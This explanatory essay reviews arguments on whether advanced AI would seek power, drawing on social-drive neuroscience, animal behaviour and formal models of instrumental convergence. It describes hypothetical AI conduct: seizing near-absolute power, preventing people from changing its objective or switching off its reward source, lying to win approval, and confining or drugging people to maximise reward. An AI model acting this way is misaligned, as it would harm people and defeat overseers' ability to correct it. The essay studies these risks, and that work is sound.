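
The easy-to-please agent prefers the position that rules out the outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the position that favours the outcome it likes. We can't say which position an agent will choose unless we know which kind of agent it is.

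The bottom row is what Tarsney calls absolute power. No agent does better in any other row, so agents' behaviour is easier to predict when absolute power is within reach. Near-absolute power is more realistic and nearly as attractive. How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. Suppose failure is worth 0. A hard-to-please agent that can already favour one outcome would accept any chance of failure below 50 percent to gain absolute power. An easy-to-please agent in the same position would accept only a chance below 17 percent, and if it could already rule out the outcome it dislikes, it would accept no risk.

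Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than that of an AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to such power and trying is dangerous. But he adds that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

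An agent can gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that each would accept any other topping someone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could get their preferred pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. So agents seem to compete for power when they want incompatible things and won't defer to one another. This resembles competition for a resource. It requires other agents, but not that any of them care about status.

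### If the sceptics are right

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. If engineers also gave this agent a craving for rank, it would have a reason to control others, and removing the craving would remove that reason. LeCun's advice to leave out such cravings would work for this agent, and perhaps for many others with modest goals.

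The argument would work because fetching milk gives an agent no sufficient reason to seek control. Sociality would be only one source of control-seeking, not the general cause. An agent without social drives whose goal was to make as much money as possible might still find control worth having, if it could get it easily and cared about little else.

Removing every social drive could also remove Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank, which are that he cares about other people and about fairness. An agent that cared about neither would have only Gallow's kind of reason not to rob it, that the robbery might take too long or fail.

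## The view that social feeling restrains control-seeking

Byrnes thinks that feelings such as Thorstad's concern for other people and for fairness keep most people from taking whatever they could get away with. Like Bostrom and Russell, he expects advanced AI to seek power by default, which leaves him with a puzzle about humans. People have goals and can plan ahead, so they too should often find it useful to deceive others and take control. Most of the time they don't, and he attributes this to their social drives. His argument is roughly:

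1. An agent with goals and foresight often has something to gain by deceiving people, taking what they have or overriding their wishes.
2. Most people have such reasons too, but empathy, shame and the wish to be approved of weigh against them.
3. An agent without social drives would keep the reasons and lose the counterweight.
4. So it would be more ruthless than most people, unless something else restrained it.

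In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes bases the first step on how goal-directed programs work. Planning and reinforcement-learning programs search for actions that maximise an objective by any available means. If the objective is a person's happiness, drugging the person by force may be the surest way to achieve it. Programmers can try to prevent such results, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

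### How approval could restrain people when nobody is watching

Byrnes describes the brain as a learning system that a second, mostly hardwired system steers by supplying rewards, a picture that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts some of the rewards that concern other people into four kinds:

| | They aren't thinking about us | They are thinking about us |
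|---|---|---|
| Friends | Sympathy: we want them to be happy | Approval: we want them to like and admire us |
| Enemies | Schadenfreude: we want them to suffer | Provocation: we want to pick a fight |

In this account, the desire for approval is the main restraint on control-seeking. Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how it could restrain someone who is alone. If only the sight of a large spider felt bad, we would soon learn to close our eyes. We are safer if the thought of a spider nearby feels bad too. He thinks disapproval works the same way, so that imagining a friend's contempt hurts even if the friend will never find out what we did.

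This would make approval unlike the rewards that engineers normally use. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow the rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be seen following rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when nobody is watching. People, by contrast, take pride in following rules. He thinks pride drives most long-term plans too. Someone saving for a car, for example, enjoys being sensible now and probably tells friends about it. If that is right, few people will take even the first step of a plan that everyone they admire would find shameful.

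Byrnes also thinks approval keeps institutions honest. He guesses that about 99 percent of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself. When nearly all police officers, judges and soldiers are like this, they can find and remove the few who aren't. If none of them were, nobody could be trusted to check on the others. But some countries have very corrupt officials with ordinary human brains, and Byrnes accepts that a society also needs the right norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history, and it counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm. Approval can therefore encourage people to seek control if their friends admire conquest.

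The neuroscience is speculative. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) traces compassion, spite and the wish to be admired to a single brain circuit. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet identified the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. But the argument about AI depends only on the more modest claim that people care what others think, even when they are alone.

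### LeCun's machine with social drives

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that societies use teaching and laws to deal with people whose aims conflict with everyone else's, and that the "desire for social acceptance" also gives people instrumental reasons to behave well. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that most people value good behaviour for itself. But even on LeCun's account, a machine that didn't want acceptance would lack one of the reasons that people have to behave well.

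LeCun is open to giving machines some social drives. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed component that measures a machine's discomfort from moment to moment, as pain and hunger do in an animal. LeCun suggests that a robot could find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Like Byrnes, he would leave out the urge to dominate and would consider including something like empathy, so the two agree more than their slogans suggest.

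LeCun and Byrnes disagree about how hard it is to restrain control-seeking with social drives. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that three other drives in LeCun's design (hunger, pain and curiosity) would each give the machine a reason to seek control. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery would have a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. The social drives would have to outweigh such reasons, and LeCun's paper mentions them in only a few phrases.

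Byrnes tries to fill in the details. Suppose engineers ask people to rate video from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10 for human company, interaction, joy, praise and pain. They train a network to predict the ratings and build it into the robot, with pain counting against the total. The robot might then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would be close by, blissful and grateful. Or it might find that films of happy people also score well, and edit a film until it scored higher than any real person could. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

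This is Byrnes's guess at what LeCun had in mind, and engineers may well find a better design. But the example shows that a badly built social drive can itself be a reason to control people.

### Is psychopathy a good comparison?

Byrnes often compares an AI without social drives to a sociopath. Psychologists more often use the term psychopathy, which refers to a group of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. Byrnes writes that sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity like anyone else, but that treating them kindly doesn't make them kind in return. They may cooperate to gain someone's trust, then betray it when the situation changes. If they lacked only social feeling, their behavior would show how an intelligent planner acts without it.

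They probably differ from other people in more ways than that. In a study of 110 people, those with stronger psychopathic traits reported enjoying callous treatment of others more and friendly contact less. Those who scored high on the interpersonal traits also responded comparatively faster for social rewards than for money, perhaps because they particularly value admiration. Enjoying cruelty is a social drive, close to what Byrnes calls schadenfreude. Some of the harm psychopathic people do may therefore come from their social drives, and an AI without social drives would lack those motives.

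A reader asked Byrnes why sociopaths often seek prestige or dominance if they care so little about approval. He replied that the wish for prestige comes mainly from the approval drive and is very weak in the type of sociopath he means, though such a person might still find prestige useful. He thinks the wish to dominate comes mainly from a different social drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths and weak in others. This concedes a good deal to LeCun, because if a social drive makes some ruthless people domineering, leaving that drive out of a machine would remove one source of danger.

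Antisocial personality disorder is also a mixed category. Byrnes tentatively thinks it includes some people with what is basically an anger disorder and others whose bodies react unusually weakly to events. He uses "sociopaths" to mean the second group. But they may also fear punishment less, so it is hard to tell how much of their ruthlessness comes from a lack of sympathy and how much from a lack of fear. Another reader reported having almost no guilt or concern for others but a very strong wish to be liked. Byrnes suspected that this reader felt guilt without noticing it. If he is wrong, someone can badly want approval and still lack much of the restraint that Byrnes attributes to that desire.

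Psychopathy is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't make people considerate. It is weaker evidence about control-seeking, because an agent can be ruthless in its methods without wanting much control. A callous person who mostly wants amusement may lie and steal but have no interest in running anything.

### When social drives encourage control

Byrnes accepts that social drives also produce rivalry and a desire for status. He traces much status-seeking to the same wish for approval that makes people follow norms. People can also punish others to impress someone. In one of his examples, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. Carol gets angry at a dishonest acquaintance partly because her anger will show Doris that she values honesty as well. If restraint and status-seeking come from the same drive, engineers may find it hard to build in one without the other.

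Schadenfreude and provocation look easier to leave out. Byrnes would set the machine to treat everyone as a friend, so that neither arose. But he worries that a machine without a major human emotion might be worse at simulating what people feel, and its sympathy depends on simulating that well.

Sympathy moves people to relieve suffering, but it also moves them to look away, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. A powerful agent whose only social drive was sympathy might be much worse. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes expects such an agent to maximise pleasure, perhaps by putting everyone on heroin drips, regardless of what they wanted. He relies on approval to prevent this, because most people take some pride in respecting what others want. So an AI could care a great deal about how people feel and still take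 control of their lives. Respect for their choices, which is only one part of social feeling, would restrain it.

### Approval won by deception

An agent that wants approval can also get it dishonestly. Byrnes thinks an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. If it simply wanted a particular person's approval, it would probably be willing to lie and cheat to get it. An AI powerful enough to alter human brains could make people adore it.

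He also considers whether people are decent mainly because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An AI that could lie without risk might lack this restraint. Sznycer's *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019) gives this worry some support. It proposes that shame evolved to limit how much others devalue us when damaging information gets out, and that guilt evolved to put things right when we have given too little weight to the welfare of someone valuable to us. An agent that didn't need anyone's help or good opinion would gain little from either emotion.

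But an emotion's trigger can differ from the function it evolved to serve. People can feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes observes that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right, yet he hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much care. He concludes that he takes pride in honesty itself. He currently thinks such pride can survive a huge difference in power, but only if the agent acquires it in the right way. He hopes that an AI that innately enjoyed clearing up confusion would come to take pride in telling the truth, much as someone who loves the taste of wine may become a proud connoisseur.

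One scrupulous person's introspection is weak evidence for this. A reader of *6 reasons* reported the opposite experience. They chose a fictional character to replace the person whose approval they imagined, and began to feel proud of selfish acts. If a human can do that by imagination alone, an AI able to modify itself might do it much more thoroughly.

### Restraint without social feeling

LeCun thinks engineers can write much of the necessary restraint into a machine's objective. In the 2019 debate, he compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. LeCun said people correct their mistakes, and gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had given a very powerful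 system the wrong objective in the first place. The example is encouraging only while people can still change the objective, and an agent that sought control would have a reason to stop them.

An AI might hold back from seeking control even if it cared about no one, either because conflict was risky for it, as in the Hawk-Dove game, or because its goals were too limited for power to be of much use. Byrnes's argument gives us reason to want something to restrain control-seeking, but it doesn't show that only social feeling can do this.

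Language models may already have picked up some social restraint by imitating people, and Byrnes doesn't expect today's models to be ruthless by default. His main worry in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) is still a different kind of AI, one that would learn the way the human brain does. But he also expects language models to become ruthless if developers make them rely mainly on planning towards goals. One of his readers pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language models' training.

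Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026) applies a similar argument to language models. A model without any drive to help others of its own accord might adopt the persona of a sociopath, because few other characters in its training text entirely lack such a drive. Forethought considers this one of its weaker arguments. The training text also contains many bored clerks who do their jobs and harm nobody. But if the argument is right, an engineer who tried to train the social drives out of a language model could end up with a ruthless character instead of a neutral tool.

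## Whether solitary animals seek control

LeCun's main example of an animal with no drive to dominate is the orangutan, which he describes as non-social. Biologists have followed wild orangutans on Borneo and Sumatra for about five decades. Much of what they report about females fits his description, but much of what they report about males doesn't.

### Flanged males

Adult male orangutans come in two forms. A flanged male has large cheek pads, called flanges, and a throat sac with which he makes long, loud calls. He weighs 50 to 90 kilograms, up to twice as much as an unflanged male, who has neither feature but can still father young. An unflanged male may grow flanges at any age from about 14 to 30, or never, and the change is permanent. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) describes flanged males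 as intolerant of each other. When two meet, they keep apart or fight. Flanged males are also dominant to unflanged males and often take an unflanged male's place beside a female.

At Gunung Palung National Park on Borneo, 81 percent of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, according to Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*. Some had lost an eye, and others had torn cheek pads, missing fingers or deep wounds in the back. Most males there seem to have been injured in at least one fight. LeCun and Zador may still be right that male orangutans fight over females "occasionally", since a scar can last for years and a single fight can leave one.

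On Sumatra, a dominant male orangutan can gain a great deal of control over mating. Dunkel, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, explain that the dominant flanged male in an area attracts females with his calls and may stay with a fertile female for weeks, with a near monopoly on mating with her. He also hears the calls of other flanged males and is likely to chase them away. If they stay quiet, females don't come to them, and they are too slow to go looking.

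Dunkel and colleagues think this may explain why many Sumatran males delay growing flanges for years. A small, quick unflanged male can still find some females whom the dominant male isn't guarding. At Suaq, on Sumatra, the team recorded one male growing flanges in a combined 58 years of observing unflanged males. At Tuanan, on Borneo, where dominance is less stable and females mate with several flanged males, it recorded four in 35 years. Five males are too few to give reliable rates, but the head counts also fit the explanation. Suaq had 30 unflanged males and 14 flanged ones, while Tuanan had 11 and 21. If the explanation is right, one male's control over mating can affect how his rivals' bodies develop, even though all of them spend most of their time alone.

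This is dominance in the strict sense, because the same male regularly gets his way over the same neighbours. It challenges LeCun's view more directly than a hummingbird chasing bees from its flowers does.

### How much the males control

A male who monopolises one female for a few weeks doesn't necessarily father most of the young. *No More Sneaking Around* (Kralick 2026) recounts that in the first paternity study, at Ketambe on Sumatra, three unflanged males had fathered six of the ten offspring. All later studies found that flanged males did better. At Gunung Palung, Scott and colleagues identified the fathers of six offspring. Five were flanged, and the team didn't know which form the sixth had at the time. No single flanged male came close to a monopoly, since the most successful male in each five-year period fathered a third of the young on average. On the 759 occasions the team examined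 when a male and a female kept company, flanged males could displace unflanged ones but couldn't stop other males from joining a female.

Males don't defend territories either. Kralick cites several studies that found adult males' ranges overlap, contrary to an earlier theory that males guarded a range against outsiders. This roughly fits the cost-benefit rule for territories. A range large enough to feed such a big animal on scattered fruit is probably too large to patrol, but a male can guard one female by staying next to her.

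Unflanged males generally tolerate each other and avoid flanged males. Early researchers described them as adolescents who could mate only by stealth and force. Later work showed that many are fully adult, and that both flanged and unflanged males mate with and without force. Kralick reviewed 124 publications on the subject and found that the old description persists mainly outside primatology, in writing about the evolution of human male aggression. Responding to LeCun's description of orangutans as peaceful by describing them as uniformly violent risks repeating this mistake.

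Male orangutans may provide the clearest case of control, and it involves no fighting. Kunz, Duvot and colleagues (2020), in *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans*, found that males generally started and maintained their associations with females. When females were with males, they moved more and fed less relative to how much they moved, especially at Tuanan, where long periods with a male also raised their stress hormone levels. Males often try to prevent a female from leaving, which Kunz and colleagues suggest is an indirect form of sexual coercion. A male that does this is trying to control where another animal goes, which is closer to what people fear from a powerful AI than a fight between equals is.

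### Females and their young

Female orangutans are much less aggressive. In 7,041 follows at Gunung Palung, Knott and colleagues recorded 97 incidents of aggression between females, none involving physical contact. They also cite an exception that other researchers reported from Tuanan. A young female attacked an older resident she had repeatedly clashed with, an unflanged male joined in, and the older female died. The researchers think the male caused the fatal injuries and that the young female couldn't have killed her alone.

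The sexes probably differ because males have more to gain from driving others away. A female gives birth about once every 7.6 years, so chances to father young are rare, and a male may gain one by driving off a rival. The most a female gains by driving off a neighbour is some fruit.

A further question is whether orangutans are non-social at all. *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost* (Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues, October 2026) used 15 years of observations of 14 mothers and their 31 infants at Tuanan. A mother usually raises one infant at a time, so the infant has no sibling its own age to play with. On days when her infant played with another, a mother travelled about 40 percent farther and spent less time feeding than on days when she was alone with it. On days with company but no play, she travelled about 20 percent farther. The day before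 they met, mothers tended to head towards the other mother's usual area. They also used shared areas more when the neighbour's infant was close in age to their own.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that mothers arrange these meetings for their young. The forest has few large, predictable fruit trees where mothers might meet by accident. The mothers also don't groom each other or form alliances, so they seem to get little out of meeting. Even so, play was rare, occurring on only 6 percent of the days with complete records, and nearly all of it involved relatives.

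Orangutans live alone but don't seem indifferent to others, so they are a poor stand-in for an agent without social drives. LeCun can't cite peaceful females as proof that such an agent would be peaceful, nor can his critics cite fighting males as proof that it would fight, because both sexes may well have social drives. The critics can still say that an animal doesn't need to live in a group to seek dominance.

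### Solitary and group-living species compared

Orangutans are only one kind of solitary animal. Sorting species by whether they live in groups and whether they defend a resource gives four combinations, and each has at least one example:

| | Defends a resource | Mostly doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary | Red squirrel, pea crab, blind mole rat | Bush Karoo rat, orangutan |
| Group-living | Human, striped mouse | Mountain gorilla |

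The top left of the table contains solitary animals that try to control resources, so control-seeking doesn't require group living. All the animals in the table compete for something, but those in the right-hand column don't defend resources, so competition doesn't always produce defence. The species weren't picked at random, so the table shows only that each combination exists. Some species also fit their categories imperfectly. Male orangutans defend no territory but do guard mates, and a female Karoo rat will often charge at an unrelated neighbour caged beside her lodge. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, class humans as both social and territorial. Striped mice belong in the same category if we count their attacks on unrelated mice as defence.

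Red squirrels show how much the resource matters. In the Pinaleño Mountains of Arizona, each squirrel stores conifer cones in a central heap and defends about 0.3 hectares around it, against its own species and others. Abert's squirrels, introduced there in 1941, eat the same cones but keep no central store. Their ranges are 35 times as large, according to *Seed Removal Increased by Scramble Competition with an Invasive Species* (Minor and Koprowski, 2015). A winter's food in one heap is easy to steal and fairly easy to guard, unlike cones scattered over ten hectares.

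Minor and Koprowski also measured how well the two species compete. They put single cones in wire tubes around the forest, some of them too narrow for the larger Abert's squirrel. Half the cones were gone after 12.8 days where only red squirrels could get in, compared with 7.3 days where both species could. The newcomers control no food supply of their own, but they deprive red squirrels of food just by reaching it first. A red squirrel that completely controls its heap can still lose out this way, because guarding the heap doesn't stop Abert's squirrels from taking cones elsewhere.

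Mountain gorillas live in stable groups of about ten, but the groups don't drive each other out of their ranges. Seiler, Boesch and colleagues tracked ten groups in Uganda for *Space partitioning in wild, non-territorial mountain gorillas* (2017). One group shared about two-thirds of its yearly range with its neighbours but almost none of the core area it used most. In seven of the ten groups, less than 9 percent of the core overlapped with a neighbour's. The other three overlapped much more, perhaps because groups had recently split.

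The gorillas seem to manage this by avoiding each other. Groups made less use of places their neighbours had used, and earlier research found that groups met less than once a month on average. So an animal can have an area almost to itself without excluding others. We couldn't distinguish this arrangement from well-defended territories using a map alone.

### When defence causes solitary living

The argument that dominance comes from social life assumes that an animal's social life shapes how it treats rivals. But an animal may also live alone because it keeps others out, in which case its treatment of rivals shapes its social life.

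The pea crab *Tunicotheres moseri* lives inside a sea squirt, a soft, bag-shaped animal that filters seawater. The host provides shelter, probably food, and a place to mate. Biologists expect such crabs to defend hosts that are small, simple in shape and scarce, because one crab can then guard the whole host. Consistent with this, earlier comparisons found that crabs on sea anemones tend to defend them and live alone, while crabs on sea urchins, which are larger and more complex in shape, live in groups and don't defend them.

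For *Territoriality and Conflict Avoidance Explain Asociality (Solitariness) of the Endosymbiotic Pea Crab* (2016), Ambrosio and Baeza opened 482 sea squirts from Tampa Bay, Florida. Of those with crabs inside, 71 percent had only one. In summer and autumn, lone crabs were more common than they would have been if crabs had settled at random. About four in five hosts were occupied in those seasons, so a crab without a host had few empty ones to choose from.

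In the laboratory, researchers offered female crabs either an empty host or one with another female inside. All 85 crabs entered the empty hosts, starting after about 4 hours on average. They took about 16 hours to start entering an occupied host, and longer to get all the way in. Residents usually sat at the bottom of the host but moved up to the opening when an intruder came, apparently to block it. Even so, 38 of 42 intruders got in. The researchers never saw two crabs fight over an empty host.

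Ambrosio and Baeza therefore doubted that defence could fully explain why the crabs live alone. When they let crabs choose between an empty host and an occupied one, 33 of the 41 that made a choice picked the empty one. Newly released young also preferred water that had held empty hosts to water that had held occupied ones, so they can probably smell an occupant. Some of the 12-hour delay in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from the intruder's reluctance to enter, and not from anything the resident did. The best evidence of active defence is that residents moved to the opening, but the researchers saw this in only nine crabs.

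Still, if defence even partly causes solitary living, we can't treat solitary living as a neutral condition for testing whether animals seek control. Some species may be solitary because their members are good at excluding others. The same problem affects any comparison in which group-living animals are more tolerant, because intolerant animals are unlikely to form groups.

### Solitary rats that get along

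The bush Karoo rat lives alone but often tolerates other adults. This is a good reason to doubt biologists' long-held assumption that most solitary mammals live alone because they don't tolerate each other. That assumption owes a lot to 1950s research on European hamsters, whose mothers become hostile to their young at puberty. Makuya and colleagues watched bush Karoo rats at their lodges 2,062 times over more than two years. They saw two or more adults there on 230 occasions, and one chased another in only about a third of these. Mothers stayed friendly with daughters who had moved out months earlier.

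Makuya and colleagues think the rats live alone because they leave home when they mature and aren't drawn to each other's company. Their home ranges are tiny, and the young often settle close to their mothers. Females were mildly aggressive at their own lodges, most strongly in the breeding season, when food was abundant and more lodges were free. If they had mainly been protecting food or shelter, we would expect more aggression when these were scarce.

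An animal can therefore lack any wish for company without being hostile. This is probably the best support in the animal record for LeCun's hopes, although he doesn't mention this species. The support is limited because the rats do have ties to their relatives, and their tolerance may depend on having enough food and shelter.

The blind mole rat of the Middle East, another solitary rodent, is very different. Each adult lives in its own tunnels, which it digs and patrols. *Alone, in the dark* (Kashash, Smarsh and colleagues, 2022) reports that when one mole rat enters another's territory, one or both often die. They fight more when competition for resources is greater. Digging takes a lot of energy, and the tunnels contain the animal's summer food store, so losing them would presumably be a heavy loss.

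Females fight too, though less intensely, and the males' aggression didn't depend on their testosterone levels, so LeCun and Zador's appeal to testosterone doesn't fit this species.

But mole rats aren't indifferent to others either. They drum on the tunnel ceiling with their heads and neighbours answer, which probably helps them keep their distance. Young mole rats live peacefully with their mother and siblings for about two months, then become aggressive towards them and leave. Adults find it extremely stressful to meet another mole rat outside the mating season. We could call this an anti-social drive, but it is still a built-in motive directed at others. So although mole rats show how violently a solitary animal can defend a resource, we can't tell from them what the same animal would do if it cared only about its tunnels and food.

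### Killing in 1,024 species of mammal

Hand-picked species could support either answer. Gómez and colleagues instead searched for published records of how mammals die and found more than four million deaths in 1,024 species, about a fifth of all mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths that its own members had caused, then looked up whether it was social or solitary and whether it was territorial.

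Gómez and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the mammal family tree, rather than simply comparing group averages, because related species resemble each other through inherited traits. Killing members of the same species is common among primates but rare among bats. If we counted each bat species as separate evidence, a trait inherited from one peaceable ancestor could look like dozens of independent cases.

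On average, members of the same species caused about 0.30 percent of mammal deaths, with a standard error of 0.19. Nearly 40 percent of the species had at least one recorded case. Killing was more common in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. The effect of territoriality did not detectably differ between social and solitary species.

Social mammals kill each other more than solitary ones do, even after allowing for territory. LeCun could cite this as evidence that competition over defended space isn't the whole explanation, since group living would then make no further difference. But territorial species also kill each other more, whether or not they are social, and his critics could cite that against the idea that the urge to control others comes only from social life. If it did, it is hard to see why holding a territory should matter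 among solitary animals.

Animals also fight over things other than territory. Mountain gorillas aren't territorial, but males compete for mates, and Knott and colleagues list 23 observed or inferred cases of males killing infants. An infant's death lets its mother conceive again sooner, possibly with the killer. These deaths would count as an effect of sociality in a table that records only whether a species holds territory, although competition for mates explains them well. So part of the apparent effect of group living may be an effect of competition.

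Group-living animals also meet each other much more often. Suppose that members of a social species meet a hundred times as often as members of a solitary one, and that twice as large a share of them are killed by their own species. If other causes of death are equally common in both, a meeting between the social animals is one-fiftieth as likely to end in a death. Byrnes, who thinks that social feeling restrains people, could therefore accept that social animals have the higher share of such deaths and still argue that they are gentler. Gómez and colleagues didn't measure how often animals meet, so their results can't show whether he would be right.

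### Why killing is a poor measure of control

Gómez and colleagues left out nonlethal aggression because researchers record deaths more precisely. That is sensible for studying lethal violence, but most of the control described so far doesn't involve killing. A red squirrel that chases every intruder from its cones would add nothing to the count, and neither would a male orangutan who keeps a female from leaving. Because rivals who expect to lose will give way, an animal may need to kill less the more secure its control is, and a species in which one male decided everything could have a score of zero.

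The figure also includes deaths that have little to do with control, such as those of young abandoned by their mothers and animals hurt by accident. Because it is a share of all deaths, it also depends on how many animals die of other causes. If 2 in every 100 deaths are killings and predators then double the total number of deaths, the share falls to 1 percent, although the animals are as violent as before.

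People also miss killings, perhaps more often in solitary species. In July 2015, researchers at Gunung Palung found a young orangutan mother, Walimah, whom they hadn't seen for 82 days. She had lost her infant and part of her left foot. Nobody saw what happened, but Knott and colleagues judged that a fall, a sun bear, a clouded leopard and a human were all unlikely causes, and concluded that a male had probably killed the infant and bitten Walimah as she fought him. If they are right, this is the first known case of a male killing an infant in wild orangutans. Even among apes that researchers watch closely, 26 of the 53 infant killings by males that Knott and colleagues collected were inferred from evidence like this. Gómez and colleagues found that a species' score didn't depend on how many individuals the records covered, which suggests that small samples didn't distort the scores, but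 unseen deaths still could have. If solitary animals more often die unseen, the real gap between them and social animals is smaller than it looks.

### What natural selection rules out

Evidence from animals shows that some solitary species also try to control resources or each other. It is much less useful for predicting what an artificial agent would do, because natural selection shaped every animal species.

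A red squirrel that let others take its cones would be less likely to survive the winter, so the squirrels alive today descend mostly from ones that guarded their cones. They may have inherited a readiness to chase intruders without understanding what chasing achieves. If so, LeCun can say that solitary animals have their own instinct for control, which a machine would also lack. Pointing to another solitary species wouldn't answer him, since that species would also have evolved.

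Selection alone doesn't fully explain the differences between these animals, since Abert's squirrels, red squirrels, the tolerant Karoo rat and the lethally aggressive mole rat all evolved. The differences seem to depend partly on what each animal needs and whether it can guard it. This fits Boudry's view better than LeCun's, because Boudry expects evolved creatures to be selfish whether or not they are social. But Boudry also expects a machine that never evolved to be harmless by default, and evidence from animals can't test that because all animals evolved.

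Some of the motives clearly don't carry over to AI. Male orangutans and gorillas fight over chances to reproduce, which an AI has no reason to want unless people build it to copy itself or let it compete to do so. Food stores and shelters have closer parallels, since an AI needs electricity and hardware. Animals can also learn when defence is worthwhile, as the doves on Barbados may have done when their seed became clumped and predictable. But a dove that learns to defend seed has inherited its hunger and probably its willingness to fight, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether an agent that had inherited neither would learn to do the same.

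## What happens when model agents share scarce resources

Researchers can build an artificial agent with no inherited hunger or readiness to fight, then give it something to compete for. Mathematical models show when such an agent would gain by taking from others, and simulations show whether agents learn to do so by trial and error.

The theorems about POWER don't settle this question, because each covers a single agent. They would need further assumptions to show that an agent keeping its own options open takes options from others.

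### Taking from people the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there, and those actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

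Some plans pay for themselves. Building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later return more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a cheap lunch. Let u be the best result the agent can get in all the other regions without resources from this one, and U a result it could get there with the proceeds of a cheap lunch. Let Δu be the most that the state of this region could matter to the agent, from worst to best. They prove that every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

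U − u > Δu

For an indifferent agent, Δu is 0, so any improvement elsewhere is enough. The agent compares what it gains with what it loses, as in Brown's condition for defending a territory.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means the agent has burnt it. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible.

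Suppose the agent starts with no energy and four 0s in its own region, while people live in another region with four 1s. If it leaves the people alone, it can burn two of its own bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, for a score of 4. Now suppose each 1 in the people's region is worth w to the agent. Leaving the people alone then scores 2 + 4w, while burning their bits still scores 4, so the agent leaves them alone only if w is at least 0.5.

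An agent that cares about a region can still harm the people there. In the bit universe, it leaves at most one 0 in the region because it either burns the 0s or turns them into 1s, so people who liked their 0s lose them. The agent's concern for the region protects these people only if the agent wants roughly what they want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They find it implausible that it would, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Some people expect machines to leave us alone because space contains so much more energy than Earth, but the two argue that an agent could take both. Others expect machines to trade with us, which an agent in the model does only while trading brings in more than force would.

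These conclusions assume that the agent can act in every region at once and is indifferent to how long it takes, so stripping the Earth never delays its work in the asteroid belt. An agent with limited time might go to the richest places first and never reach us. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also notes that the model relies on substantial assumptions about the regions and how resources move between them.

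As in the theorems about POWER, other people are only part of the environment in this model, and the agent already knows how they will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limitation and suggest other frameworks for studying agents that compete with equally powerful ones. Their theorems show when an agent will take resources that it can get by using up few of its own, but much less about when it can get a capable rival's resources that way.

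### Does one agent's gain have to be another's loss?

Turner and colleagues conjecture, based on their result about shutdown, that agents gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for this and suggests a possible one, in which an agent that wants options could take resources both to widen its own choices and to stop people from using those resources to narrow them. But the agent would still have to value options enough to accept what happens to those people.

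Turner and colleagues also cite earlier work that used a related measure, called empowerment, in games between a human and a program. Programs that tried to minimise the human's empowerment behaved as adversaries, while programs that tried to maximise it were helpful. The designers chose whether the program would try to reduce or expand the human's options. The conjecture is that an agent with neither goal would often still behave as an adversary.

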